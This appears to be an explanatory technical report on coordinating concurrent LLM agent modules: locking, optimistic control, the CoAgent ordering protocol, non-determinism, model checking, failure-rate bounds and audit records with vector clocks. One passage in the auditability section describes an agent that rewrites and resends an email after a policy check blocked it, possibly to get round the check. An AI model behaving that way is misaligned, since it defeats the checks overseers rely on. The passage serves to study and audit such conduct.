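Khan designed edit-review and plan-execute to produce the extremes, and left more to chance in triage. But triage is one small pipeline, and Khan warns against treating any of these figures as the rate in deployed systems.

In a repeat of the experiment, locking removed stale-generation from all three workloads, while under ordinary snapshot isolation it still occurred in 3% of triage sessions. With sessions matched by random seed, serializable snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens than no protection on plan-execute. Khan found no clear increase on the other two workloads. Locking also added few tokens on edit-review and plan-execute, but on triage it increased token use by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan's range of 1.6 to 2.3 times comes from these triage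 results.

In edit-review, both methods dropped the reviewer's changes in every session. This removed the stale review but left nothing in its place, and the low overhead excludes the work of producing a valid review. A separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini included the repeated work, and the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of operations that the system aborted. At an abort rate of 50%, serializable snapshot isolation would use about 54% more tokens.

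For programs with good tests, letting some errors through may be more efficient than preventing them all. Cursor's later system gave each worker its own copy of the code and stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Lin reports that this requirement had nearly halted work because many agents tried to fix the same small mistake. Without it, the error rate stayed small and steady, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. This approach works only when errors can be found and repaired later, so it suits code better than payments.

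### A fixed order with notices

Locking and optimistic control are designed for modules that can only wait or start again. A language model that is told a value has changed can also check whether its plan depended on that value and repair only the affected part. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent around this ability.

Lyu and colleagues show why notifying every agent about every relevant change can lead to endless updates. Suppose agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, agent B must set *y* to half of *x*, and both numbers start at 8. If A runs first, *x* becomes 4 and then *y* becomes 2. If B runs first, the final values are swapped. Either result is acceptable.

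When A and B run together, both read 8, so both write 4. A then gets a notice that *y* is now 4 and changes *x* to 2, while B gets a notice that *x* is now 4 and changes *y* to 2. Each change triggers another notice, so the values fall to 1, then to a half, and the agents never finish. Each agent responds correctly to every notice, but nothing determines whose value comes first.

If A comes first in a fixed order, only B receives notices. A sets *x* to 4. B first sets *y* to 4, then is notified that *x* has changed to 4 and corrects *y* to 2. A is not notified of B's changes, so the run ends with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2, the same result as running A and then B.

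#### How the protocol works

CoAgent sits between the agents and the system they act on, and every tool call passes through it. At launch it gives each agent a rank. The final state must match what the agents would have produced by running one after another in that order. Five rules achieve this while the agents run at the same time:

1. A read returns the value as the agent itself and earlier-ranked agents have left it. CoAgent hides the writes of later-ranked agents. For files, it keeps a copy after every write. For things it can't copy, such as a list of running programs, it can record the list after every write. If neither works, it undoes the later-ranked writes, performs the read, and lets the affected agents decide whether to try again.
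2. A write takes effect immediately. If a later-ranked agent has already written to the same object, CoAgent has to correct the order. When that later-ranked write replaced the whole value, CoAgent only records the earlier-ranked one, because the replacement would have erased it anyway. When the writes build on each other, as with additions to a list, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked ones and applies them all in rank order.
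3. Every tool that can reverse its writes comes with an inverse. The tool first saves what it will need for the reversal, then acts. Before deleting a database, for example, it saves the contents.
4. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends that agent the new value before its next reasoning step. The agent decides whether to keep, change or withdraw what it planned. Notices never go from later-ranked agents to earlier-ranked ones.
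5. If an action has no inverse, such as sending an email or making a payment, CoAgent blocks it until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. After that, no earlier-ranked write can arrive and make the action wrong.

The run ends when no agent has anything left to write and no notices are pending. A notice can restart an agent that has already finished. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the final state matches the rank order. In the server-cluster case, the second agent responded to a notice by correcting one field instead of repeating its task. The run took 32.8 seconds, only one second longer than with no coordination.

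#### The ten-workload test

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on the colliding pairs of tasks mentioned earlier, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster. Two agents, both using the low-cost model DeepSeek v4 flash, ran each pair ten times under every method. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Correct results | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | Interruptions per trial |
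|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The reference | 1 | 1 | None |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04 | Substantially above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | About 5% below serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | None |

Agents running in parallel with no coordination were only about 1.5 times as fast as agents running one at a time. CoAgent kept most of that speedup, while locking and optimistic concurrency control lost nearly all of it.

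These tasks were a hard test for locking and optimistic control because the pairs always competed for the same objects and the agents read widely, which made conflicts almost certain. This largely explains why optimistic control looks so much worse here than in Khan's trials, where its overhead depended on how often it had to abort. An agent whose modules rarely touch the same data may do well enough with a simple check before commit. The test also used only two agents at a time, so it doesn't show how CoAgent performs when each write may send notices to ten other agents.

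### Testing the assumptions

CoAgent's guarantee depends on each notified model correctly judging whether a change matters. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged its relevance. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

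If a model had a 5% chance of misjudging each notice, a run with 14 notices would have about an even chance of at least one mistake. CoAgent also can't tell a mistaken dismissal from a correct one, because in both cases the agent reads the notice and carries on. For an important action, the builder could combine notices with a conditional write that checks the requirements again, so that the model would save most of the work without being the only safeguard.

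The protocol also depends on accurate footprints. If a tool changes something outside its declared footprint, nobody receives a notice. CoAgent reduces this risk by letting the model fill in only certain fields of a tool call, so that the model can't direct the call at an undeclared object. However, CoAgent can't work out every side effect of a call, and it can't detect changes that a person or program makes to the cluster without going through it.

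On systems without ready-made tools, another language model, called the ToolSmith, writes the tools and declares their footprints. Over 71 cluster tasks it produced 25 tools, including 12 that write, each with a working inverse. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents using an unrestricted command line. The tools were therefore useful, but the results don't show that their footprints were complete, because the tasks ran one after another and a missing entry does harm only when another agent is working at the same time. In the PostgreSQL tests, a check that relied on declarations missed every undeclared hazard, so gaps in the ToolSmith's footprints could also let conflicts through.

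An inverse restores an object but does not undo everything that happened in between. If CoAgent withdraws a faulty program after ten seconds, customers may already have used it. The guarantee covers only the state at the end of the run, so before then other systems can read values that CoAgent will later correct.

This is a particular problem for modules that run without a natural end, as ALTER3's did for hours. Under CoAgent's rules, a later-ranked module could not take an irreversible action until every earlier-ranked module had committed. To use the protocol in such an agent, the builder would have to divide the modules' work into short tasks with clear endings. Even then, a robot's movements are difficult to handle, because walking back to the starting point does not undo a collision.

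### When the order is consistent but wrong

All of these methods can at best show that a run fits some consistent order, not that the actions were justified or that the right module prevailed.

A change outside the ordered data can remove the justification for an action. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks the stock, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it places an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is reasoning, the database can still record the order in a serial history. A check of the certificate file's contents also passes, because the file hasn't changed.

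He and Yu's remedy is to record every input the model received and keep those inputs valid until the order is final. Their prototype prevented all the anomalies in its tests and added about 3 milliseconds to each commit. But the remedy works only if whoever controls each input cooperates. If a certificate issuer won't confirm the certificate's status or keep it unchanged, the same gap remains.

Even when every input is valid, someone has to choose the order in which tasks take effect. Suppose a user asks for a meeting at 3 p.m. and then corrects it to 4 p.m., and two modules handle the requests at the same time. If the correction comes first in the serial order, the meeting ends up at 3 p.m. and the run is still serializable. Strict serializability also requires the serial order to match real time, but only when one task finishes before the other starts. These two tasks overlap, so it would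 allow the same result.

In CoAgent, the builder chooses the order by ranking the modules, and these ranks work differently from an arbiter's priorities. An earlier-ranked module receives no notices about later ones, so they can't disturb its plan. But when modules overwrite the same value, the last-ranked module's value remains. If a budget module sets a spending limit of $500 and a shopping module sets it to $800, ranking the budget module first leaves the limit at $800. To give the budget module the final say, the builder has to rank it last, and then its irreversible actions wait the longest. The builder has to choose the ranking based on each module's purpose, because a serializability check will pass with either order.

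## Testing whether the combined behaviour is predictable

Once the builder has chosen rules for commands and shared state, the next job is to find out how the modules behave when they run together. "Predictable" can mean three things here, and each needs its own test:

- Repeatable: the same input leads to the same action.
- Bounded: every outcome stays within limits that the builder set beforehand.
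- Foreseeable: an inspector who knows the rules can say which module will prevail.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The previous section described two modules that each set one number to half of the other. If a lock makes the module that starts second wait for the first to finish, the agent ends with 4 and 2 or with 2 and 4, depending on which module starts first. Both results are acceptable, so the agent is bounded, but it isn't repeatable. In the canary case, if every step took exactly as long each time, the two agents would leave the canary on the bad image in every run, which is repeatable but out of bounds. A fixed ranking makes the winner foreseeable, but if the winner is a language model, nobody can be sure what command it will issue.

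Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue for comparing only the properties of an output that later steps depend on, rather than requiring identical outputs. For a coding agent, these might be tested behaviour, new dependencies and the files it changed, so two patches with the same properties count as equivalent even if their code differs. Before the run, the builder sets the conditions a result must meet, and a result that fails them never becomes the official state. This works for results that can be held until they are checked, but not for an email that a module sends during the run.

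A builder can test whether the combined behaviour is predictable by giving an inspector the rules and the inputs from a set of past conflicts, hiding the outcomes, and asking which module won each time. An inspector who scores no better than someone who always names the most frequent winner can't predict much.

### Where the variation comes from

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) lists what can change between two runs from the same state: model outputs, random numbers, human decisions, clock readings, and the order in which the system takes simultaneous proposals. With parallel modules, runs can also differ because messages are lost, memory searches return different results, or prompts or priorities change during a run.

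Model outputs vary partly by design. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. In practice, a hosted model can still give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the total. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions in the model's calculations. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

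*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on five models and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero. Distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, and small changes to the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A module choosing between two nearly equal actions is therefore probably less repeatable than one with an obvious choice.

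Small differences have more time to grow in agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Ten identical evaluations of the same agent gave overall scores that differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. That setting also lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a builder who uses it may make an agent less successful without making it repeatable.

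Results vary more on single tasks than the averages show. One agent, given five attempts at each task at its usual temperature, succeeded at least once on 52.9% of tasks and every time on 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which it both succeeded and failed. For a stronger agent, that share was 27.1%.

Those models were open, but closed commercial models have the same problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Scores remained low for all the models. The agents also varied more in the order of their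 actions than in the kinds of action they took, and that order can determine whether modules that share state conflict.

Timing can change the outcome even if every model output stays the same. In Khan's LangGraph experiment, live traffic reached a database that did not exist yet. The effects happened in the wrong order only when the tools took different lengths of time. When they all took equally long, the order was correct in every run.

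Messages can also get lost or damaged. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected faults into messages between agents, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal. The review also cites the classical result that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement between modules if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one module may crash. The other modules can't tell whether a silent module has crashed or is still reasoning. Builders usually handle this by setting a time limit, but then the outcome can depend on whether a slow module responds in time.

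A repeatability test has to restore the agent's memory, prompts and any adjustable weights, as well as repeat the user's request. If a module searches a shared memory, for example, a new record can push an older one out of the results, so the same question returns different text ten minutes later. An agent that rewrites its own prompts, as ALTER3 does, may be fairly repeatable from a restored state and still behave differently every day.

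### Why reading each module is not enough

An inspector who reads two modules of five steps each has read ten steps, but those steps can interleave in 252 ways. For modules with *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ steps, the number of interleavings is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)! / (*n*₁! × *n*₂! × … × *n*ₖ!)

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to arrange all the steps. Dividing by the bottom leaves only the arrangements that keep each module's steps in order. Two modules of five steps each can be combined in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, three in 756,756, and four in about 11.7 billion. At one test a minute, testing every ordering of three modules would take almost a year and a half.

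The canary case is small enough to write out in full if each agent has only two steps:

| Order of steps | Image on the canary |
|---|---|
| A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates | Good |
| A lists, B reads, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| A lists, B reads, B creates, A repairs (the measured run) | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, B creates, A repairs | Bad |
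| B reads, B creates, A lists, A repairs | Good |

Only the two serial orders work. Neither agent's own steps contain an error that a reader could find, yet four of the six orders fail. (This isn't a failure rate of two-thirds, because the orders aren't equally likely.)

An inspector can learn more by reading the connections between modules. Khan examined sixteen common ways of arranging agents and found six in which one agent could read data that another was writing in the same step. When Khan ran these six concurrently, stale-generation occurred in all 20 trials with each of three models, and it never occurred in the other ten arrangements. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that searches workflow definitions for defects, including concurrent writes to a shared channel, before anything runs. The tool found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source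 projects, though that total covers every defect type. Such checks take little effort and can show that a collision is possible, but the builder still has to find out what it would do.

### Searching every order in a small model

The canary table checks a model by hand. A model checker is a program that does the same for larger cases. The builder writes a small abstract version of the agent in a formal language such as TLA+. This version has two parts, according to *Specula* (2026): a model of the steps the system can take, and invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For the canary, the invariant could be that geo and its canary run the same image once both agents have finished.

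The checker begins at the starting state and tries every step that any module could take next. It stores each new state it reaches and does the same from there until it finds no new states. If a state breaks an invariant, the checker prints the steps that led to it. Many interleavings pass through the same states, so this takes far less work than running each interleaving separately. The checker treats a language model's possible choices as branches. For example, if a reviewer can approve a draft or ask for changes, the checker tries both, even if the real model rarely picks one of them.

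Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination rules for 48 tasks with three to seven agents, then checked the rules this way. Thirty sets of rules passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The models had between 30 states and 7.7 million, and every check took less than a minute. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, and the faults came from messages. In one common fault, a coordinating agent stops after receiving the expected number of messages, and a worker whose tool failed then sends another that no agent reads.

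A passed check covers only the system sizes the builder tried. Khan's checker finished one model with two agents, one memory cell and three operations after exploring 9.3 million states. With three agents and at least six operations, it had explored more than 150 million states after ten minutes and still hadn't finished. A failure found in a small system, however, can also occur in larger ones, because the extra modules can stay idle while the same steps happen.

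The check also covers only the conditions the builder wrote down. Xia and colleagues checked for deadlock, but not for livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress, or starvation, in which one agent never gets its turn. They left these out because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft. They did not check the quality of the agents' work either.

The biggest gap is between the model and the real agent. For ordinary code, *Specula* describes comparing the model with recorded runs, since a run that the model doesn't allow shows where the two differ. Language-model agents can depart from the checked rules at any time. Xia and colleagues put the rules into the agents' prompts and added a monitor that rejected undeclared messages and locks but did not enforce the order of steps. In 8.8% of those runs, the agents still ended in deadlock or livelock. On 15 tasks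 where they compared checked rules with unchecked ones, checking still cut such failures from 31.1% to 14.1%.

### Running the serial-order test

Testing the real modules covers what the model leaves out. The serial-order test uses the standard from the previous section, that a parallel run should end as some serial run could have ended:

1. Save a starting state that can be restored, including memory and prompts, and list the properties of the end state that matter.
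2. Run the modules one at a time in every order, restoring the starting state before each run. Repeat each order several times if the modules use language models.
3. Collect the end states and strike out any that would be unacceptable, since a serial order can also give the wrong result.
4. Run the modules in parallel from the same start, with different delays before their reads, writes and messages.
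5. Count the runs that end outside the remaining set, and examine each of them.

Two modules have two serial orders, four have 24 and six have 720. With more modules, the map of footprints can reduce the number of orders to test. Eight modules have 40,320 orders, but if they form two groups of four, and the groups share no data or outputs with each other, only 24 orders need testing in each group. This relies on the map being complete, so some of the parallel runs should still include all eight modules.

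Lyu and colleagues used a version of this test for CoAgent. They wrote the acceptable results by hand for each pair of tasks, which is easier with two agents and two known orders. Collecting end states from real serial runs takes longer but can reveal results the builder didn't expect. The model may not produce every legitimate result in those serial runs, so someone has to examine any parallel run that ends outside the set.

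The delays need the most care. A test of LangGraph with simulated tools that all took one second would have found no fault. Random delays are better, but they can miss a collision that is only possible for a short time. If a collision occurs in 1% of runs, 120 runs have a 30% chance of missing it. The builder can cause the collision deliberately by pausing one module after it reads a value until another module has changed that value. The builder can also drop, repeat and delay messages to test message delivery, the other main source of variation.

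The test should check effects in the outside world rather than the transcript. In all 33 turns in which Khan's models requested several tool calls together, the transcript listed the results in the requested order, even when the effects had happened in a different order. Comparing end states can also miss events during the run, since a robot can hit a table and still finish in the right place. If such events matter, the builder has to check them separately.

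### What zero failures establishes

If a fault occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If 120 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5%. If the true rate were higher, 120 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Ten failure-free runs give a bound of 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failure-free runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A bound of 2.5% may be good enough for an agent that drafts documents, but an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day could still get 25 wrong a day.

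The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Khan's trial of causal-cascade protection ran 200 sessions with each of three models. The relevant sessions were the 120 in which a supervisor model retracted a plan, and there were no failures among them. Of these, 89 came from Llama 3.2 (44.5% of its sessions), 31 from GPT-4o-mini (15.5%) and none from Claude Haiku 4.5. The separate bounds are about 3.3% for Llama and 9.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and the trial gives no bound for Claude. Khan also had a proof that the method prevents the fault, so the result didn't depend on the count, but most builders will have only the count.

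A new model version, a different prompt, heavier server load or a slower tool can change the rate. The runs may not be independent, for example if they all took place in one quiet hour on the same server. A builder who repairs a fault should restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Can an inspector foresee which module prevails? | What bounds the outcome? | What must the inspector read? |
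|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Yes, if the ranking has no loops and it is clear which modules are issuing commands | Whatever limits the winning module | The ranking and the active commands |
| Weighted voting | By calculation, though a near-tie can switch with a little noise | The list of commands, and any vetoes | Every vote and weight, and how old each vote is |
| Messages and shared memory | Rarely, because no written rule settles it | Nothing, unless the builder adds a check | Each module's prompt, messages and retrieved records at that moment |
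| Serial ordering | Yes for overwritten values, if the order is fixed in advance | The end states of the serial runs | The order and the footprints |

Bryson's simulated animals show how much harder one design can be to inspect than another. In Edmund, the design with a ranked list of drives, 20 of the 26 thresholds took one of four standard values. In the parallel network, the 75 weights that weren't 1 or −1 took 37 different values. An inspector could read Edmund's priorities from its plan, but would have to calculate the network's. The comparison measures the effort of inspection, and nobody tested whether inspectors could predict Edmund's choices better than the network's.

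None of the four rules makes a language model's output repeatable. Fixed priority and serial ordering limit the effects of timing, but the modules' own outputs still vary. Shared memory is the least predictable because this variation also changes the records that other modules later retrieve, which affects which module prevails.

### Does removing the controller make an agent less predictable?

The case for saying yes begins with timing. A controller that runs modules one after another leaves one interleaving where three five-step modules running freely have 756,756. It can also catch mistakes before they spread, which fits the lower error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured under central coordination. Xia and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they ran the same 48 tasks under four arrangements. These are the results with GPT-5-mini:

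| How the agents coordinated | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator handled every lock and message | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Checked rules in the prompts, with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked rules in the prompts, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator, the most centralised arrangement, got stuck least often, and the chat room got stuck most often. But the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it completed far fewer tasks than the monitored agents, which made their own decisions within checked rules. The mediator is the better choice for a builder who wants to foresee whether the agents will get stuck, while the monitored agents are better for foreseeing whether the job will get done.

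The argument against a controller built from a language model is that it is itself hard to predict. Bjarnason and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues tested agents without parallel modules, and the results still changed from run to run. A controller passes such variation on to every module it directs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that the controller's errors will cascade through the tasks it delegates, where later checks can't catch them.

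Lost messages can also hurt a centralised design more than a flat one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, agents in a flat arrangement still succeeded 53.0% of the time when messages failed, compared with 3.2% for agents in a hierarchy. But agents in a sequence did about as badly as the hierarchy, at 3.3%. The flat arrangement did better because the evidence had a second, direct path, which a builder could also add to a hierarchy.

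If the modules use the same models with or without a controller, removing the controller adds variation from timing and removes only the variation that the controller itself introduced. The agent becomes less repeatable if the added variation is larger than the variation removed, but none of these studies measured this by running identical modules many times with and without a controller. Foreseeability is easier to judge. A controller that follows a short written rule makes the agent's behaviour easier to foresee than it would be with free-running modules, but a language model that decides afresh each time which module goes first may not.

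## Deciding what to record

An agent can pass every test in the previous section and still settle a conflict badly once people are using it. Investigators will have only what the agent recorded at the time. They will want to know what each module proposed, what it had read, which rule decided between the proposals, and what happened to the one that lost.

### The conflict record

For every proposal, the record needs to include the module that made it, the event that caused it, the versions of the data the module had read, the proposed action, and the module's priority or weight at that moment. For the decision, it needs to include the rule applied, the rule's version, the outcome, and the time.

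The following invented record comes from a customer-service agent in which a refund module and a fraud module can both command the payment service:

| Field | Refund module | Fraud module |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Customer's message 881 | Card processor's alert 52 |
| Versions read | Order 4471, version 17 | Order 4471, version 18 |
| Proposed action | Pay the customer $120 | Hold all payments on the order |
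| Priority in force | 2 | 1 (highest) |
| Time of proposal | 14:03:22.410 | 14:03:22.416 |
| Outcome | Rejected, and module notified | Carried out |

The arbiter adds what the two proposals have in common: version 9 of the rule "highest priority wins" settled the conflict at 14:03:22.431.

The fraud module overrode the refund module because it ranked higher, but the two had also read different versions of the order. If version 18 shows that the customer kept the goods, the refund module may have proposed the payment because of a stale read, and only the ranking stopped the payment. A log of completed payments would not show this.

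As with conditional writes, the software that serves the data should fill in the versions, not the model. The outcome should come from the payment service's reply, because a command can fail after the arbiter sends it. The priority or weight has to be the one in force at the time. In the earlier steering example, an auditor who had only the votes couldn't explain the turn.

An auditor should be able to use the rule's version to find out who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging approvals, each with an owner, a reason and a scope, alongside technical events. The log it describes mainly covers a model's training and deployment, but the same kind of entry could record who ranked the fraud module above the refund module.

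Without an arbiter, no component sees both conflicting proposals, so each module has to write its own log entry, even when it decides not to act. The auditor then matches the entries by the data they refer to. In an agent like ALTER3, each entry also needs to include the module's prompt at the time and the memories it retrieved.

### Why clock times do not give the order

In the example, the refund proposal's timestamp is 6 milliseconds earlier than the fraud proposal's, but the refund proposal may not have come first, because modules on different machines use different clocks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore treats each timestamp as a range. If each clock could be wrong by 10 milliseconds in either direction, the refund proposal came between 22.400 and 22.420 seconds past 14:03, and the fraud proposal between 22.406 and 22.426. These ranges overlap, so the timestamps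 don't show which proposal came first.

Clocks drift apart unless something corrects them. Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* puts the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, or 86 milliseconds a day. Network corrections reduce this error but never remove it, and what remains can matter because some tool calls finish in a few milliseconds.

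Modules on one machine can share a clock, but even a perfect clock can't show what information had reached a module when it acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a testing agent that reports to a second agent, the committer, that a piece of code has passed. The committer decides whether to merge the code into the project. The tester then finds a failure and sends another report, but the committer merges the code before that report arrives.

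The committer had not yet received the failure message when it merged. A log ordered by sending time places the failure before the merge, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the committer ignored it. The merge was still a bad result, but the auditor should look for the cause in the slow message, or in a rule that allowed merging before the tests were complete.

### Logical and vector clocks

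Lamport defined an order that depends on what each part of a system could know, not on the time of day. Event *a* happens before event *b* if any of these holds:

1. Both occur in the same module, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
3. *a* happens before some other event that happens before *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, which means neither could have affected the other through the system. When modules share a memory, an auditor can treat reading a value as receiving a message from the module that wrote it. The versions in the conflict record link each read to the write that produced the value.

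A logical clock turns this order into numbers. Each module keeps a counter, adds one at every event, and attaches its value to every message it sends. A module that receives a message raises its own counter to the attached number if that is higher, then adds one. An event therefore has a higher number than any event that happened before it.

An event with a lower logical clock number did not necessarily influence one with a higher number. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* notes that if two modules write to copies of the same database and their writes are numbered 42 and 45, nobody can tell from the numbers whether the second module had seen the first write or the two writes were concurrent. Systems that need a complete order can break ties with any fixed ranking of the modules. That works for deciding whose turn is next, but an auditor who reads the resulting order as a sequence of causes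 will infer causes that didn't exist.

A vector clock avoids this by keeping one counter for every module. According to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), Fidge and Mattern invented it independently in 1988 and 1989. In *Why Logical Clocks are Easy*, Baquero and Preguiça explain it as shorthand for a list of every event that could have influenced the current one. The vector [2, 3, 3], for example, stands for the first two events in module A, the first three in B and the first three in C.

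At every event, a module adds one to its own entry. It attaches the whole vector to each message. A module that receives a message takes the larger of the two numbers for every entry, then adds one to its own. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when

V(*a*)ᵢ ≤ V(*b*)ᵢ for every module *i*, and V(*a*)ᵢ < V(*b*)ᵢ for at least one.

Bollig's case needs only three events, if receiving the report and merging count as one:

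| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock [tester, committer] |
|---|---|---|
| The tester reports a pass | 1 | [1, 0] |
| The committer receives the report and merges | 2 | [1, 1] |
| The tester finds a failure | 2 | [2, 0] |

The pass happened before the merge and the failure, since neither entry in its vector, [1, 0], exceeds its counterpart in their vectors. The merge and the failure have no order relative to each other because the merge has the higher committer entry and the failure has the higher tester entry, so neither agent could have known of the other's step.

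The conflict record should therefore hold a vector for each proposal as well as a time. Suppose the first number in each vector is the refund module's entry and the second is the fraud module's. If the refund proposal had the vector [6, 2] and the fraud proposal had [5, 4], neither module had received information about the other's proposal when it made its own. If the refund proposal had [6, 4] instead, the fraud proposal could have reached the refund module before it proposed the payment.

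Tracking this adds little processing time or data in a small agent. In Bollig's system, with four agents, each event took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds to process and each message carried 1.2 KB of extra data. In a separate test, the extra data grew from 1.1 KB with two agents to 17 KB with 32. This data includes the results of conditions that the system was monitoring, so vectors alone would take less space. Some agents need no vectors. *Token Coherence* (2026) notes that version numbers are enough to order changes to one shared item, and that vectors may become necessary when changes to one item depend on another item.

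Clocks of this kind cannot detect a causal link outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. The same problem arises in a robot when the arm module moves a cup and the camera module then detects the cup in its new place. Wall-clock times are useful here because they are the only evidence of order unless someone adds the link by hand.

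Even a correct order of events shows only that an earlier event could have influenced a later one. Ojewale and colleagues likewise argue that audit trails in general establish the sequence of events, but that people must judge cause and responsibility.

### Five dimensions of auditability

The framework that Nian and colleagues propose gives a builder a way to check the design of the record. Each of its five dimensions corresponds to a question that an auditor must be able to answer:

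| Dimension | Auditor's question | What it requires for a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Every proposal, with enough detail to reconstruct it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Retries, approvals, and modules switching on or off |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent obey its rules? | Every field that a rule refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The modules, the rule, and whoever approved the rule |
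| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Most of the dimensions have numerical measures. Action recoverability, for example, has one measure for the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and another for the share of necessary fields that survive. The builder decides which actions are relevant. Nian and colleagues list actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, but not rejected proposals. An agent could therefore score 100% on both measures and keep no record of a conflict. If the builder counts proposals as actions, an agent that records only the winner in each two-sided conflict scores 50% on the first measure.

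Recording an action's whole lifecycle matters because the same final action can have different histories. In one example, an agent sends an email with a person's approval. The record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent had changed the text and tried again, so an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get round the check.

The lifecycle coverage measure is poorly suited to parallel modules. Nian and colleagues model a run as a single sequence of steps and count each unbroken stretch of one activity as a phase. Two planning steps and two checking steps make two phases if the planner finishes before the checker starts, and four if the modules alternate. When the steps are concurrent, both orders are equally valid, so the score can depend on the order in which the log lists them. A builder can avoid this by measuring each module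 separately.

Their treatment of responsibility is easier to extend. They trace a simple action along a chain from the component that acted back to the person who asked for it. They replace the chain with a network of influences when several components produced an outcome together. In the refund example, that network would include both modules, the card processor's alert, the arbiter and the person who approved the ranking.

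The framework is still a proposal, and Nian and colleagues have not used it to audit a complete system. They do not say what scores are high enough, and they accept that agents with physical effects may need further dimensions.

### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Checking a rule against a record can have three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. Nian and colleagues call the third result undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant entry, because a verdict requires each field to appear in at least one of them. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it means a builder can't make up for a missing field by logging more events.

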